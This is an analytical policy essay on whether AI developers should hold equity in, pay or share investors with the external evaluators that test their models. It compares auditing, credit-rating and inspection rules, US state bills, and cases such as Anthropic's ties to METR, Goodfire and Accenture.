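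The evaluator then has to set the threshold for a dangerous result. If the model completes 46 of 100 break-in tasks, a threshold of 40 produces a warning and one of 50 produces a pass. Evaluators can guard against convenient choices by fixing the threshold before testing. But the developer has usually run similar tests itself, so its director may roughly know the score while the evaluator is still choosing the threshold.

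Timing matters because a warning three weeks before release could delay the model, while one three weeks after release will probably lead to a patch. If the evaluator delays a warning by spending an extra month on checks, the delay looks like diligence. The evaluator can also choose how to word its report. "We found no evidence that the model can complete an attack unaided" and "the model completed every stage of the attack but one" could describe the same results.

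Developers can already limit what evaluators publish without owning any part of them. In November 2026, METR released a report on how quickly Anthropic was developing its models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (post reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. Under its separate agreement on embedded evaluation, METR can publicly object to redactions. A part-owned evaluator could have the same right, but a director appointed by the developer might advise against using it.

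Promotions may have the largest effect over time, and outsiders would find it the hardest to detect. If the evaluator's chief executive passes over a researcher who wrote a harsh report and gives the next project to a colleague the developer finds easier to work with, other staff will notice. After a few years of such choices, the developer may not need to apply pressure, because the evaluator will employ people who would have reached milder conclusions anyway.

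A developer that owns no shares in its evaluator can still influence an evaluation's scope, timing and publication, because it controls access to the model. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators worry about this influence. Shares that come with a board seat also give the developer influence over decisions the evaluator would otherwise make alone, such as which tests to develop and whom to promote.

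### Bias without dishonesty

An evaluator's staff might resist all this pressure and still favour the investor. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, written after a series of American accounting scandals, Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006) argue that conflicts of interest change how auditors see the evidence, a process they call moral seduction. In their view, most compromised auditors do not fit the common picture of someone who weighs the client's money against the risk of getting caught.

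A financial stake biases an auditor gradually. An auditor who would prefer a particular answer accepts the evidence for it quickly and searches the evidence against it for flaws. Each judgment looks defensible by itself. Next year's audit starts from this year's lenient judgments, and a stricter reading would mean admitting that the earlier reports were wrong.

Psychologists and economists have produced the initial bias in the laboratory. In an experiment that Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1995, participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. They all read the same documents and earned money for accurately guessing what a judge had awarded, but the plaintiffs guessed considerably higher than the defendants. The gap was much smaller when participants learned their side only after reading the documents.

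If Moore and colleagues are right, penalties for dishonest reports will do little to reduce this bias, because the reports' writers believe what they write. The lawsuit experiment suggests a partial remedy in which analysts interpret test results before they know whose model produced them. A laboratory could do that with anonymised transcripts, but an evaluator embedded in the developer's office already knows whose model it is. Supporters of a ban conclude that the conflict of interest itself must be removed.

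However, the theory is as much an argument against fees and friendships as against shares. Moore and colleagues were writing about auditors who depended on their clients for fees but weren't owned by them. A developer's stake can bias an analyst only if she knows about it and cares what the investor thinks. She probably cares if she holds options on the evaluator's shares and expects the developer to invest again at a higher price. If she works on a fixed salary and doesn't know who the shareholders are, the stake gives her no reason to favour the developer. An experiment with a lawsuit also can't show how large the bias would be among professionals with reputations to protect. Research into credit ratings is more informative on that question.

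### Would an owner protect the evaluator's credibility?

Defenders of equity stakes reply that an owner has more reason than anyone to keep its evaluator honest, since an evaluator is worth very little if nobody believes its findings. This argument is true but limited, as some simple arithmetic shows.

Let *s* be the developer's share of the evaluator, *R* the value that the evaluator would lose along with its credibility, and *L* the cost to the developer of an adverse report. Suppose for now that everyone finds out if the developer gets a report suppressed. The developer then loses *s* × *R* on its shares and avoids *L*, so its shares give it enough reason to protect the evaluator's honesty only if

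*s* × *R* > *L*.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator is worth $1 billion, all of which depends on its credibility, and a developer owns 5% of it. An adverse report would delay the developer's next model by 50 days, at a cost of $10 million a day. Suppressing the report would cost the developer its $50 million stake but save it $500 million. The developer would lose money by suppressing the report only if it owned more than half of the evaluator or if the delay were shorter than five days.

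Suppression may also stay secret. If *p* is the chance that someone exposes it, the expected loss on the shares is only *p* × *s* × *R*. The table shows the largest cost the developer would accept from an adverse report to protect its shares in the same $1 billion evaluator.

| Developer's stake | Exposure certain | 20% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $10 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $40 million |
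| 50% | $500 million | $100 million |

With a 5% stake and a 20% chance of exposure, the developer would want the evaluator to be honest about any problem that costs less than $10 million. Most findings might well fall below that threshold. The evaluator could publish dozens of critical reports about small faults with the developer's full support and build a reputation for strictness, but that reputation would be no evidence of how it would handle a finding that could stop a release.

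A developer that keeps suppressing adverse reports will probably get caught, but it saves money each time. Suppose five such reports come up over several years, and the developer suppresses each one until somebody exposes a suppression, which happens only after the model concerned is on sale. On average it would suppress 3.4 reports and save about $1.7 billion, against an expected loss of $34 million on its shares. The savings are 50 times the loss, the same ratio as for a single report.

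Exposure would also hurt the developer through fines, lawsuits, lost customers and the loss of a credible evaluator for its later models. If these costs come to *D*, honesty is more profitable when *p* × (*s* × *R* + *D*) > *L*. With the same numbers, *D* must exceed $2.45 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for a developer with no shares in the evaluator. The stake lowers this threshold by only 2%, so a developer that does protect its evaluator's honesty will do so almost entirely for reasons unrelated to its shares.

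An inspector backed by the firms it inspects can have a stronger incentive to inspect carefully if it also insures them. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers, which grew into the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect vehicles and medical devices in Germany. The association also insured the boilers, so it stood to lose money if it passed a dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly proposes mandatory liability insurance for AI developers, because insurers would put their own capital behind their assessments of risk. A developer's 5% stake in an evaluator that insures nobody does not expose the evaluator to a comparable loss.

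The model also implies that, purely as a financial incentive, a stake pushes the developer slightly towards honesty and a larger stake pushes it further, which is awkward for supporters of a ban. A developer with no shares wants to avoid *L* just as much as a shareholder does, but has less to lose if the evaluator's reputation collapses. The case for a ban therefore has to rest on the power that comes with the shares. A developer that owns 50% has more reason to protect the evaluator's credibility than one that owns 5%, but it is also far more able to replace the chief executive if it decides not to protect that credibility.

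### Managers who hope to sell

The formula covers only the owner's interests. The evaluator's managers have their own, and a developer can appeal to those without owning a stake.

Suppose a founder owns 30% of an evaluator worth $100 million, and a developer with no stake tells her it might buy the firm for $300 million. The sale would make her $60 million richer. If she thinks a harsh report would cut the chance of an offer from 40% to 30%, publishing it costs her an expected $6 million. The hope of another funding round creates a similar incentive, because a high price from a prominent investor raises the value of her shares.

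Employees face a version of this too. In Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), a fictional evaluator receives a job offer from the company he is judging, at four times his salary plus equity. He also worries that the company won't invite him back, and he decides on a favourable report. Bak-Coleman argues that the AEF-1 standard misses pending job offers and cannot address the promise of future access. A non-profit can encounter that promise in its ordinary dealings with a developer. Reuters reported in October that SecureBio was reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and that Anthropic would consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Nothing suggests that this affected SecureBio's judgment, but an evaluator in its position has something to gain from staying on good terms with the developer.

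A ban on stakes would leave all of these incentives in place and could strengthen one of them. Founders who can't sell a developer 10% of their firm may put more hope in selling it the whole firm later. The ban would disqualify the evaluator after the sale, but by then the founders would have their money and any lenient report would be out. A stricter rule could stop a developer from buying any firm that had evaluated it in, say, the previous two years.

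Supporters of a ban can still answer that shareholdings are unusually easy to regulate, because an outsider can check a list of shareholders but not what a founder hopes for. A developer can also provide much of what a stake does without becoming a shareholder, by sharing the cost of tools or signing a long contract. This answer is weakest for a start-up that has found no other investor. If a ban forced that firm to close, the conflict of interest would end, but the public would also lose the firm's reports.

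### When the owner is a rival

When a developer owns part of a firm that evaluates a competitor, the bias runs towards harshness instead. Suppose a warning delays the competitor's model by 50 days, and the owner gains $100 million in sales from customers who won't wait. If the owner has a 5% stake in the $1 billion evaluator and there is a 20% chance that anyone exposes an unfair report, its expected loss is only $10 million, even if exposure would make the shares worthless.

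Ownership would influence evaluations at the same points. The evaluator could favour tests that the owner's models are known to pass, or set a threshold just below a competitor's likely score. Moral seduction would also occur, since analysts who spend most of their time with one developer's engineers may come to see that developer's methods as the normal way to build a safe model.

Excessive harshness makes true warnings less believable, so it is not necessarily the safer error, even though a false alarm delays a product while a missed danger could hurt people. With the figures from the earlier example, a failing verdict from an honest evaluator should raise the reader's estimate that a model's safeguards are flawed from 30% to about 79%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival-owned evaluator would fail anything its owner's competitor built, the same verdict should raise it to only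 43%. The competitor can then cite the rival's stake and release the model anyway, even if the warning was right.

Readers also can't simply correct for harshness toward a competitor, because the bias might instead be toward leniency. Two developers that each own part of the other's evaluator might both prefer that the evaluators be lenient. A developer might also prefer a mild report on a competitor because it fears that a frightening one will bring regulation for the whole industry.

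The signatories' wording covers these cases because they object to ownership by "frontier AI companies" in general, including companies other than the one under evaluation. But according to Bak-Coleman, the forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor and doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.

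## The case for allowing stakes within limits

A rule could permit some developer stakes in evaluators and forbid others, a middle position between banning all stakes and only requiring evaluators to disclose them. On this view, the harm depends on how much of the evaluator the developer owns, which rights come with the shares, and what the evaluator does for the developer. Regulators in other industries have written such rules with exact thresholds.

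Developers A and B in the earlier comparison each owned 5% of an evaluator, but B's extra rights gave it far more influence. The evaluator's role also matters, because a stake does little harm to outsiders if the results stay private. The risk is greatest when an evaluator helps its shareholder repair a model's safeguards and later judges those same safeguards, because it is then checking its own work as well as its investor's.

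### Thresholds in auditing, credit rating and inspection

The strictest rule is Rule 2-01(c)(1) of Regulation S-X, from the US securities regulator, the SEC (2021). An accounting firm loses its independence if a company it audits has any direct investment in the firm, or has agreed to acquire one. Bonds, notes and options count as well as shares, so a client can't avoid the rule by making a loan that later converts into equity. The same clause contains a 5% threshold, but it applies to shares in the accounting firm that the client's officers or directors own.

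The rule is equally strict about investments in the client. The accounting firm, the people involved in the audit and their immediate families may not invest directly in it. Someone who inherits shares in a client gets up to 30 days to sell them, but this grace period does not apply to a client's stake in the firm.

The SEC also has a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. This test covers ties that the specific clauses do not, such as a stake held by a client's competitor. The ban on clients' stakes has probably been a small burden on accounting firms, because partners have traditionally owned the firms. It would be a larger burden in a field of start-ups that depend on outside capital.

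Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) lets a borrower own part of the agency that rates it, but the agency may not issue a rating if the borrower holds 10% or more of either the agency's capital or its votes. If the agency has already issued a rating, it must disclose the conflict immediately and consider whether to revise or withdraw the rating.

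The regulation also bars an agency from rating a company if one shareholder holds at least 10% of both, and requires the agency to disclose the tie if a shareholder holds at least 5% of both. Article 6a stops anyone with 5% of one agency from holding 5% of a second or sitting on its board, according to the text published by ESMA, the European securities regulator. Holdings through diversified funds are exempt if they give the investor no significant influence. A similar rule for AI would prevent a developer from gradually buying 5% stakes in most evaluators.

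The 5% figure comes from EU law on listed companies, which treats a holding of that size as large enough to affect voting. The European Union noted that all its registered rating agencies were unlisted. They usually had few shareholders, often with private agreements between them, so even a minority stake could bring influence. Start-up evaluators have the same features.

The rules for shared investors also cover a shareholder with a smaller holding who can otherwise exercise significant influence over the agency, but the clause on a rated company's own stake has only the 10% threshold. A company with a 9% stake and a generous contract would therefore not breach that clause, although the agency would still have a general duty to eliminate its conflicts of interest, or to manage and disclose them.

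ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for organisations that inspect products, plants and installations, contains no percentage thresholds for equity stakes. The March 2026 edition reduced the categories of independence from three to two, Type A and Type non-A (ISO, 2026). Inspection bodies have three years to switch to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*.

NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation authority, gives the wording of the new independence rules. A Type A inspection body may not share owners with a company that makes, sells or uses the items it inspects, "except where the owners have no ability to influence the outcome". This exception concerns shared investors. A manufacturer's own stake in the inspection body would come under a broader clause, which prohibits any means, including contracts, that could let the manufacturer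 influence an inspection. Anyone applying these clauses has to examine votes, board appointments, reporting lines and contracts.

The test is whether an owner could influence the result, even if nobody has tried. European Accreditation's *Question 45.1 Impartiality, ISO/IEC 17020:2012; 4.1.3n* (2023), a reply to a question about the previous edition of the standard, treats a family relationship as probably enough to make such influence possible.

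Type A status also requires independence from companies that make "similar competitive items". Of the three sets of rules, only this one specifically covers rivals. The provision would have a large effect in AI, where most frontier models compete with one another. If a developer's stake let it influence an evaluator, the evaluator would lose Type A status for that developer's models and for competing ones.

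An inspection body that fails these tests can still work as Type non-A. It must separate inspection from its other activities, and the same person normally may not both design and inspect an item. A body can be Type A for some of its work and non-A for the rest. The standard therefore lets a manufacturer own its inspector outright, as long as the inspector doesn't present itself as fully independent.

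| Tie | SEC audit rule | EU credit rating rules | ISO/IEC 17020, Type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client owns part of the evaluator | No direct investment | Below 10% of capital and votes | Only if it can't influence the result |
| Client's rival owns part of the evaluator | General test only | General duty only | Only if it can't influence the result |
| Evaluator or its staff own part of the client | No direct investment by the firm or audit team | Separate rules on agencies' and analysts' holdings | General duty to manage staff relationships |
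| Shared investor | No specific threshold | Below 10% of either; disclosure from 5% of both | Only if it can't influence the result |

### What the AI rules cover

AI standards and proposals have focused on evaluators who own shares in developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company being audited, and that everyone else on the audit disclose any equity they hold in it. They distinguish direct holdings from indirect ones, such as an index fund that includes a developer's shares, and want more detailed standards for such cases. They set no limit on a developer's stake in an auditor, but their general requirement to disclose financial relationships would cover it.

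*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. Independent verification organisations are licensed expert bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. The paper's proposal would bar people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member held direct equity in it, and would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. It has no rule on a developer owning part of an evaluator. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the fund's administrator would choose the evaluator based on factors including conflicts of interest.

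The AEF-1 standard relies largely on disclosure. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on results. As Bak-Coleman noted, it also requires disclosure when a competitor owns part of the evaluator. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, calls for independent external evaluators with appropriate access to models but has nothing as specific as the thresholds for credit rating.

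This emphasis on staff holdings probably reflects the current state of the field. Many AI experts have worked for a developer and still own its shares, while few developers have bought stakes in evaluators. But a rule on staff holdings doesn't restrict a developer's stake in the evaluator. For example, an evaluator could make every employee sell their Anthropic shares while Anthropic owned a fifth of the evaluator.

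American legislators have started to regulate evaluators too. The table gives the position in October 2026, mostly as Kalkar and colleagues summarise it.

| Law or bill | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State designation for organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
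| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Annual audits of large developers from 2028, by auditors "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved organisations |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A study of whether such organisations would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary licences for organisations independent of the AI industry |
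| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Assessments of very large developers by licensed organisations |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by licensed organisations |

California's SB 813 doesn't oblige any developer to obtain an evaluation, but the FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to retain a licensed organisation for ongoing assessment of how well the developer mitigates catastrophic risks, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July and that it was still pending there in September. The licences would come with conflict-of-interest rules, according to *HR9925*, a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA.

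The summaries of these laws and bills give no percentage limit on developers' stakes, so whether a stake is allowed will depend largely on how officials interpret words such as "independence". Illinois's phrase, "financially independent", could plausibly cover both a developer's stake in an auditor and an auditor's stake in a developer. Read more narrowly, it would require only that the auditor not need the developer's money. An auditor with plenty of other clients and investors could meet that requirement even if a developer owned some of its shares.

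### A 3% stake without votes

Suppose a developer has paid $3 million for 3% of an evaluator worth $100 million. The shares carry no votes, and the developer has no board presence, no vetoes and no information beyond the annual accounts. The developer hires the evaluator to assess a new model's safeguards and plans to publish the verdict. The table applies each rule as if it covered this assessment.

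| Rule | Could the evaluator do the work? |
|---|---|
| SEC Rule 2-01 | No, because any direct investment by a client is too much |
| EU credit rating rules | Yes, because 3% of the capital is below the 10% limit |
| ISO/IEC 17020, Type A | Yes, if the developer can't influence the outcome |
| ISO/IEC 17020, Type non-A | Yes, with inspection kept separate from other work |
| AEF-1 | Probably, with disclosure |
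| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Yes, with disclosure |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | Possibly, but the fund's administrator would choose the evaluator |
| EU Code of Practice | Depends on whether the evaluator counts as independent |
| California SB 813 | Depends on how the state agency judges independence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on the meaning of "financially independent" |
| FRONTIER Act | Not yet law; its conflict-of-interest rules would apply |

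Small changes to the example show what each of the older rules measures. If the developer bought more non-voting shares and reached 12%, the evaluator would fail the EU test but might still pass the ISO test. If the developer kept its 3% but gained the right to approve the evaluator's research budget, the evaluator would probably fail the ISO test, though the stake would still be below the EU threshold. Under the SEC rule, the developer would have to sell all its shares before the engagement, whatever rights they carried.

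The ISO test best matches the concern behind the middle position, but it is hard to apply. An assessor can read the shareholders' agreement and confirm that the developer has no veto. It is harder to decide whether the evaluator's hope that the developer will invest again next year amounts to an "ability to influence". Two assessors could disagree, and the evaluator would not know in advance whether a particular investment would disqualify it. A percentage limit is easy to check but can miss much of a developer's influence. The EU's clause on shared investors sets a fixed limit for everyone and adds a further test for smaller holders with unusual influence. A rule on developers' own stakes could do the same.

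### How the safeguards can fail

A developer with non-voting shares has no say in shareholder votes, but investors often gain influence over a start-up through contracts, as Amazon and Google did at Anthropic. Some non-voting shares convert into voting shares on a sale or at the holder's request. A rule should therefore count shares that the developer could convert, and should list the contractual rights that the developer is forbidden to hold.

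An ownership cap can fail even if every share carries one vote and nobody has a special contract. If an evaluator's founders hold 49% of the votes and a venture fund holds 48%, a developer with the remaining 3% decides every question they disagree on. Start-ups also often issue a new class of shares in each funding round and give that class its own vote on a sale of the company. A developer that bought most of a small round could own 4% of the company and control that class's vote. A cap on the developer's share of each class would deal with the second problem.

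Keeping the developer off the board prevents it from voting on budgets and appointments, but its executives can still call the evaluator's chief executive, who knows that they will soon decide whether to join the next funding round. An observer the developer sends to board meetings could also learn about an awkward finding before the evaluator has settled on its wording. A ban on board seats should cover observers and nominees the developer doesn't employ.

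Disclosure helps readers only if they can use the information. A notice that a developer owns 5% would describe Developer A and Developer B equally well. Readers would learn much more from seeing the investor's contractual rights. But even full disclosure leaves the evaluator's incentives in place, and readers still have to guess how much those incentives affected the verdict.

A recusal rule would let a developer hold a stake in an evaluator as long as the evaluator never assessed that developer's models for the public. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though the evaluator could still assess the developer's competitors. The two firms could keep developing testing tools together, but another evaluator would have to assess the developer's models for the public. This would work only if other evaluators could use those tools.

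A rule might instead require the developer to sell its shares before an assessment begins. Few people buy shares in a small evaluator at short notice. If the developer in the 3% example had to sell within 30 days and accepted a 40% discount, it would lose $1.2 million, a small sum for a large AI company. The evaluator could suffer more, because other investors might take the low price as a sign of its value. The developer could also sell to a friendly fund and arrange to buy the shares back after the report. The SEC's wording covers this arrangement because an agreement to acquire shares counts as owning them.

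Equal stakes for several developers would reduce the evaluator's reasons to favour one shareholder over another. If six developers each owned 5%, none would exceed a 10% cap, but together they would hold 30%. Although they would compete for customers, they might all want evaluations to be quick, cheap and unlikely to delay a release. A seventh developer without a stake could face a stricter standard than the six owners. The stakes could also become unequal if one developer bought more shares in the next funding round and the others declined. A limit on developers' combined holdings would be safer than a separate limit for each developer.

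Most of these measures address problems that the others miss. A low cap limits the investor's votes, a list of forbidden rights limits what it can obtain by contract, and recusal keeps the evaluator out of the case in which the investor has most to gain. None of them affects the evaluator's hope of future investment. Someone who thinks this hope is the main source of bias will find the middle position unconvincing, but a ban on stakes has the same weakness.

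### Strict rules and the small pool of experts

A common objection to strict independence rules is that AI has too few qualified evaluators to turn many away. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that excluding every expert who holds equity in a frontier company could leave too few qualified auditors, and that former employees often can't sell their shares quickly. They therefore apply their strictest rule only to lead auditors. When a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, they suggest that recent employees of a developer could serve as subcontractors with a narrow technical task.

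The paper acknowledges that, under this compromise, a lead auditor with no shares could act as a front for a subcontractor who owns shares and does the real work. It suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead auditor more reason to check the work, but not the expertise to do so if only the subcontractor has it.

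Kalkar and colleagues also describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff. They propose investing in training and certification. That would take a few years to help, but developers want evaluations now.

The scarcity of experts is a stronger argument for leniency about evaluator staff's shares in developers than about developers' stakes in evaluators. If a biology expert owns shares in a developer and can't sell them, a strict rule removes her from the audit, and there may be nobody to replace her. She can carry on working under a rule that stops a developer from buying 10% of the evaluator that employs her. The evaluator loses a source of money, but other investors, donors or governments can replace that more easily than they can provide another biologist. The field loses expertise only if the evaluator can't find the money elsewhere and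 has to shrink or close.

The number of evaluators a developer can choose from depends heavily on how the rule is written. Suppose 12 firms can test models for hacking ability, and four of them each have a different developer as a shareholder. If the rule barred developers from using any firm in which any developer held shares, every developer would have eight firms to choose from. If it barred them only from using firms in which they themselves held shares, the four investors would each have 11 choices, and other developers would have all 12. But under the narrower rule, a developer that bought shares in all four firms would have only eight choices, and those four firms would be evaluating only its competitors.

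The milder rule therefore keeps most evaluators available but lets part-owned ones judge their owners' rivals. It works less well in narrow specialities. If only two firms can test a model's ability to help design a pathogen and a developer owns part of one, recusal leaves that developer with a single evaluator, which could charge more or fall behind on the work. A regulator could allow an exception and require a second firm to review the results. Brundage and colleagues ask that evaluators justify any departure from the normal safeguards and disclose it prominently.

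The European Union faced a similar trade-off when it required borrowers to change credit rating agencies periodically for one complex type of security. It exempted small agencies because new firms would struggle to get established if they kept losing clients. An AI regulator could similarly relax ownership limits for small evaluators, for example by letting a developer exceed the normal cap during an evaluator's first three years. But the evaluator would need the developer's money most in those years, and so would be least able to resist pressure.

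## The case that fees and shared backers matter more than direct stakes

Even strict ownership rules cover only the money an evaluator raises by selling shares to a developer. Many evaluators have never sold shares to a developer but still depend on developers, or on people who own part of one, for fees, venture capital or donations. Critics who worry most about these other ties expect a ban on stakes to change little, because it would remove only one of the smaller pressures on evaluators.

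The clearest case of a direct stake is Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic joined Goodfire's Series A, an early round of venture funding, in April 2025, and that OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Menlo Ventures, one of Anthropic's largest venture backers, led the Series A. A rule against developers' stakes would have blocked Anthropic's investment but still allowed Menlo's.

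### Who pays for evaluations

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on what the model can do and what risks it poses. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders. It mapped 519 evaluations, 68% of which developers ran internally. That leaves about 166 run by others, or a little over two per card.

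The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and in some cases they receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. Their funding comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap would occur even if funders picked evaluators at random, because there are so few, but the study found significantly more concentration than chance would produce. Two evaluators that seem to check each other's work may therefore share a funder, and both could shrink if that funder cut its support.

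The study could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. Private companies rarely publish their shareholder lists, so the study is weak evidence that direct stakes are rare. Developers also decide which evaluations to cite in a system card. Counting those citations gives a four-day test the same weight as a two-month one. A map of funding can't show whether the money changed any result.

### Fees and repeat business

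Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows how much money can pass between a developer and its evaluator without an equity stake. When Anthropic announced it on 18 September 2026, each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year. The money is for capacity in general, and Accenture can work for other developers while Anthropic can hire other evaluators, so the investment is not equivalent to a $1 billion fee.

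For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the company justified this by citing the "importance and urgency of this work" and said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". According to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic had already proposed such funding in a policy framework in June. Anthropic's critics agree that the money should eventually come from these sources.

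Anthropic and Accenture expanded their commercial partnership in December 2025, when they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Anthropic's Claude models, and announced a joint product to help companies measure the value of AI in software development. They were also developing products for banks, hospitals and the public sector, TechInformed reported. Accenture's consultants therefore sell Claude to organisations that need to know whether it is safe, while their colleagues at Faculty test its safety. Accenture could lose some of those sales, as well as the evaluation contract, if Faculty produced a damaging report.

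Two facts make the conflict milder than it looks. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3% of it, though the contract would matter far more to Faculty, whose staff will do the evaluating. Accenture had also announced a similar commercial deal with OpenAI eight days before the one with Anthropic, so if a bad report put customers off Claude, Accenture could sell them ChatGPT instead. It has more to lose from findings that make customers wary of AI models in general.

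Losing a client hurts a smaller evaluator more. Suppose an evaluator sells $20 million of work a year, including $5 million to a developer that also owns 5% of its shares. Next year it hopes to raise $30 million, and the developer would have to buy $1.5 million of the new shares to keep its 5%. If a harsh report angers the developer, the evaluator could lose $5 million in annual revenue and a one-time investment of $1.5 million. It would also have to keep paying the staff it hired for that work, at least until it reassigned them.

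The comparison changes if the developer has strong contractual rights. Developer B in the earlier example could veto a new issue of shares, which in this case would put the whole $30 million at risk. So the argument that fees matter more is strongest for small passive stakes, which are also the ones the middle position would allow.

Clients can put pressure on auditors without owning any part of them. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron owned no part of Andersen and its influence came from the fees it paid, so a ban on clients owning stakes in their auditors could not have prevented this.

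Some evaluators nonetheless think they should charge. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair compensation and for modeling the field on larger, established industries. Accountants charge the companies they audit, and few people conclude that audits should be free. An evaluator that can't charge must also find another funder, who may own shares in a developer.

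### When one fund owns both sides

Venture capital funds often invest in many companies in the same industry, so some developers and evaluators share investors. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in two evaluators, Vals AI and LMArena. Vals tests models on professional work in fields such as law and finance. LMArena ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers to the same question. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, whose models both evaluators rank.

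Irregular, which tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, may now share investors with AI developers. Press reports in September 2026 named Thrive Capital and Greenoaks as leading its new funding round. Thrive led OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in 2024, and Greenoaks reportedly led a 2025 round for Safe Superintelligence, a developer founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. If the Irregular round went ahead as reported, a rule on developers' stakes would not cover the two funds' investments, because neither fund is a developer.

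The EU's 10% limit on shared investors in credit rating would not help much if applied to AI evaluators. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, so a 10% holding would be worth $96.5 billion. Few funds could buy that much. A 0.5% holding would fall below both the 10% limit and the EU's 5% threshold for disclosure, but would still be worth $4.8 billion, far more than most funds could have invested in an evaluator.

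A shared investor also has different interests from a developer in what an evaluator reports. Suppose a fund owns part of an evaluator, 2% of Developer A and 2% of A's competitor, Developer B. If the evaluator reports a fault that only A's model has, some of A's customers move to B. If it reports a fault in every developer's safeguards, customers put off buying from anyone. A loses sales in both cases, but in the first the fund's stake in B gains value.

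| | Fault in A's model only | Fault in every developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in A's value | –$2 billion | –$2 billion |
| Change in B's value | +$1.5 billion | –$1 billion |
| Change in the fund's holdings | –$10 million | –$60 million |

Developer A loses $2 billion from either report. The fund loses six times as much from the second report, because gains at B no longer make up for losses at A. The fund could support an evaluator that was strict with individual companies and still discourage it from developing tests that embarrassed the whole industry. Readers would find this bias hard to notice, because the evaluator's record would contain plenty of critical reports.

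A fund with shares in only one developer simply wants that developer to do well, and rankings strengthen this preference. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how venture funds and other investors decide where to put their money based partly on benchmark scores, which measure how well models do on standard tests. If a fund owns part of a leaderboard and part of a developer on it, a higher ranking could raise the price at which the developer sells its next shares.

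However, a fund has fewer ways than a developer to act on its preferences. It doesn't decide which models the evaluator may see, it doesn't buy evaluations, and its partners may not understand the tests well enough to know which ones to discourage. Its influence comes mainly through the board seats and vetoes that investors often get when they lead a funding round. It also has to sell its shares eventually, so it wants the evaluator to grow, which generally means winning more contracts, mainly from AI developers.

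### Donors and the dispute over METR

METR has no shareholders and does not charge developers for its evaluations, yet critics have publicly attacked its independence more than that of most commercial evaluators. According to AFP, some critics doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. One of these critics is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI.

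The Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) posted a detailed version of the charge on X on 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators. He argued that "the evaluator", METR, "is on Anthropic's payroll." Bass traced METR's funding to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to Bass, Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, where their value grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass argued that METR can't risk harming Anthropic because Good Ventures funds most of the organisations around METR.

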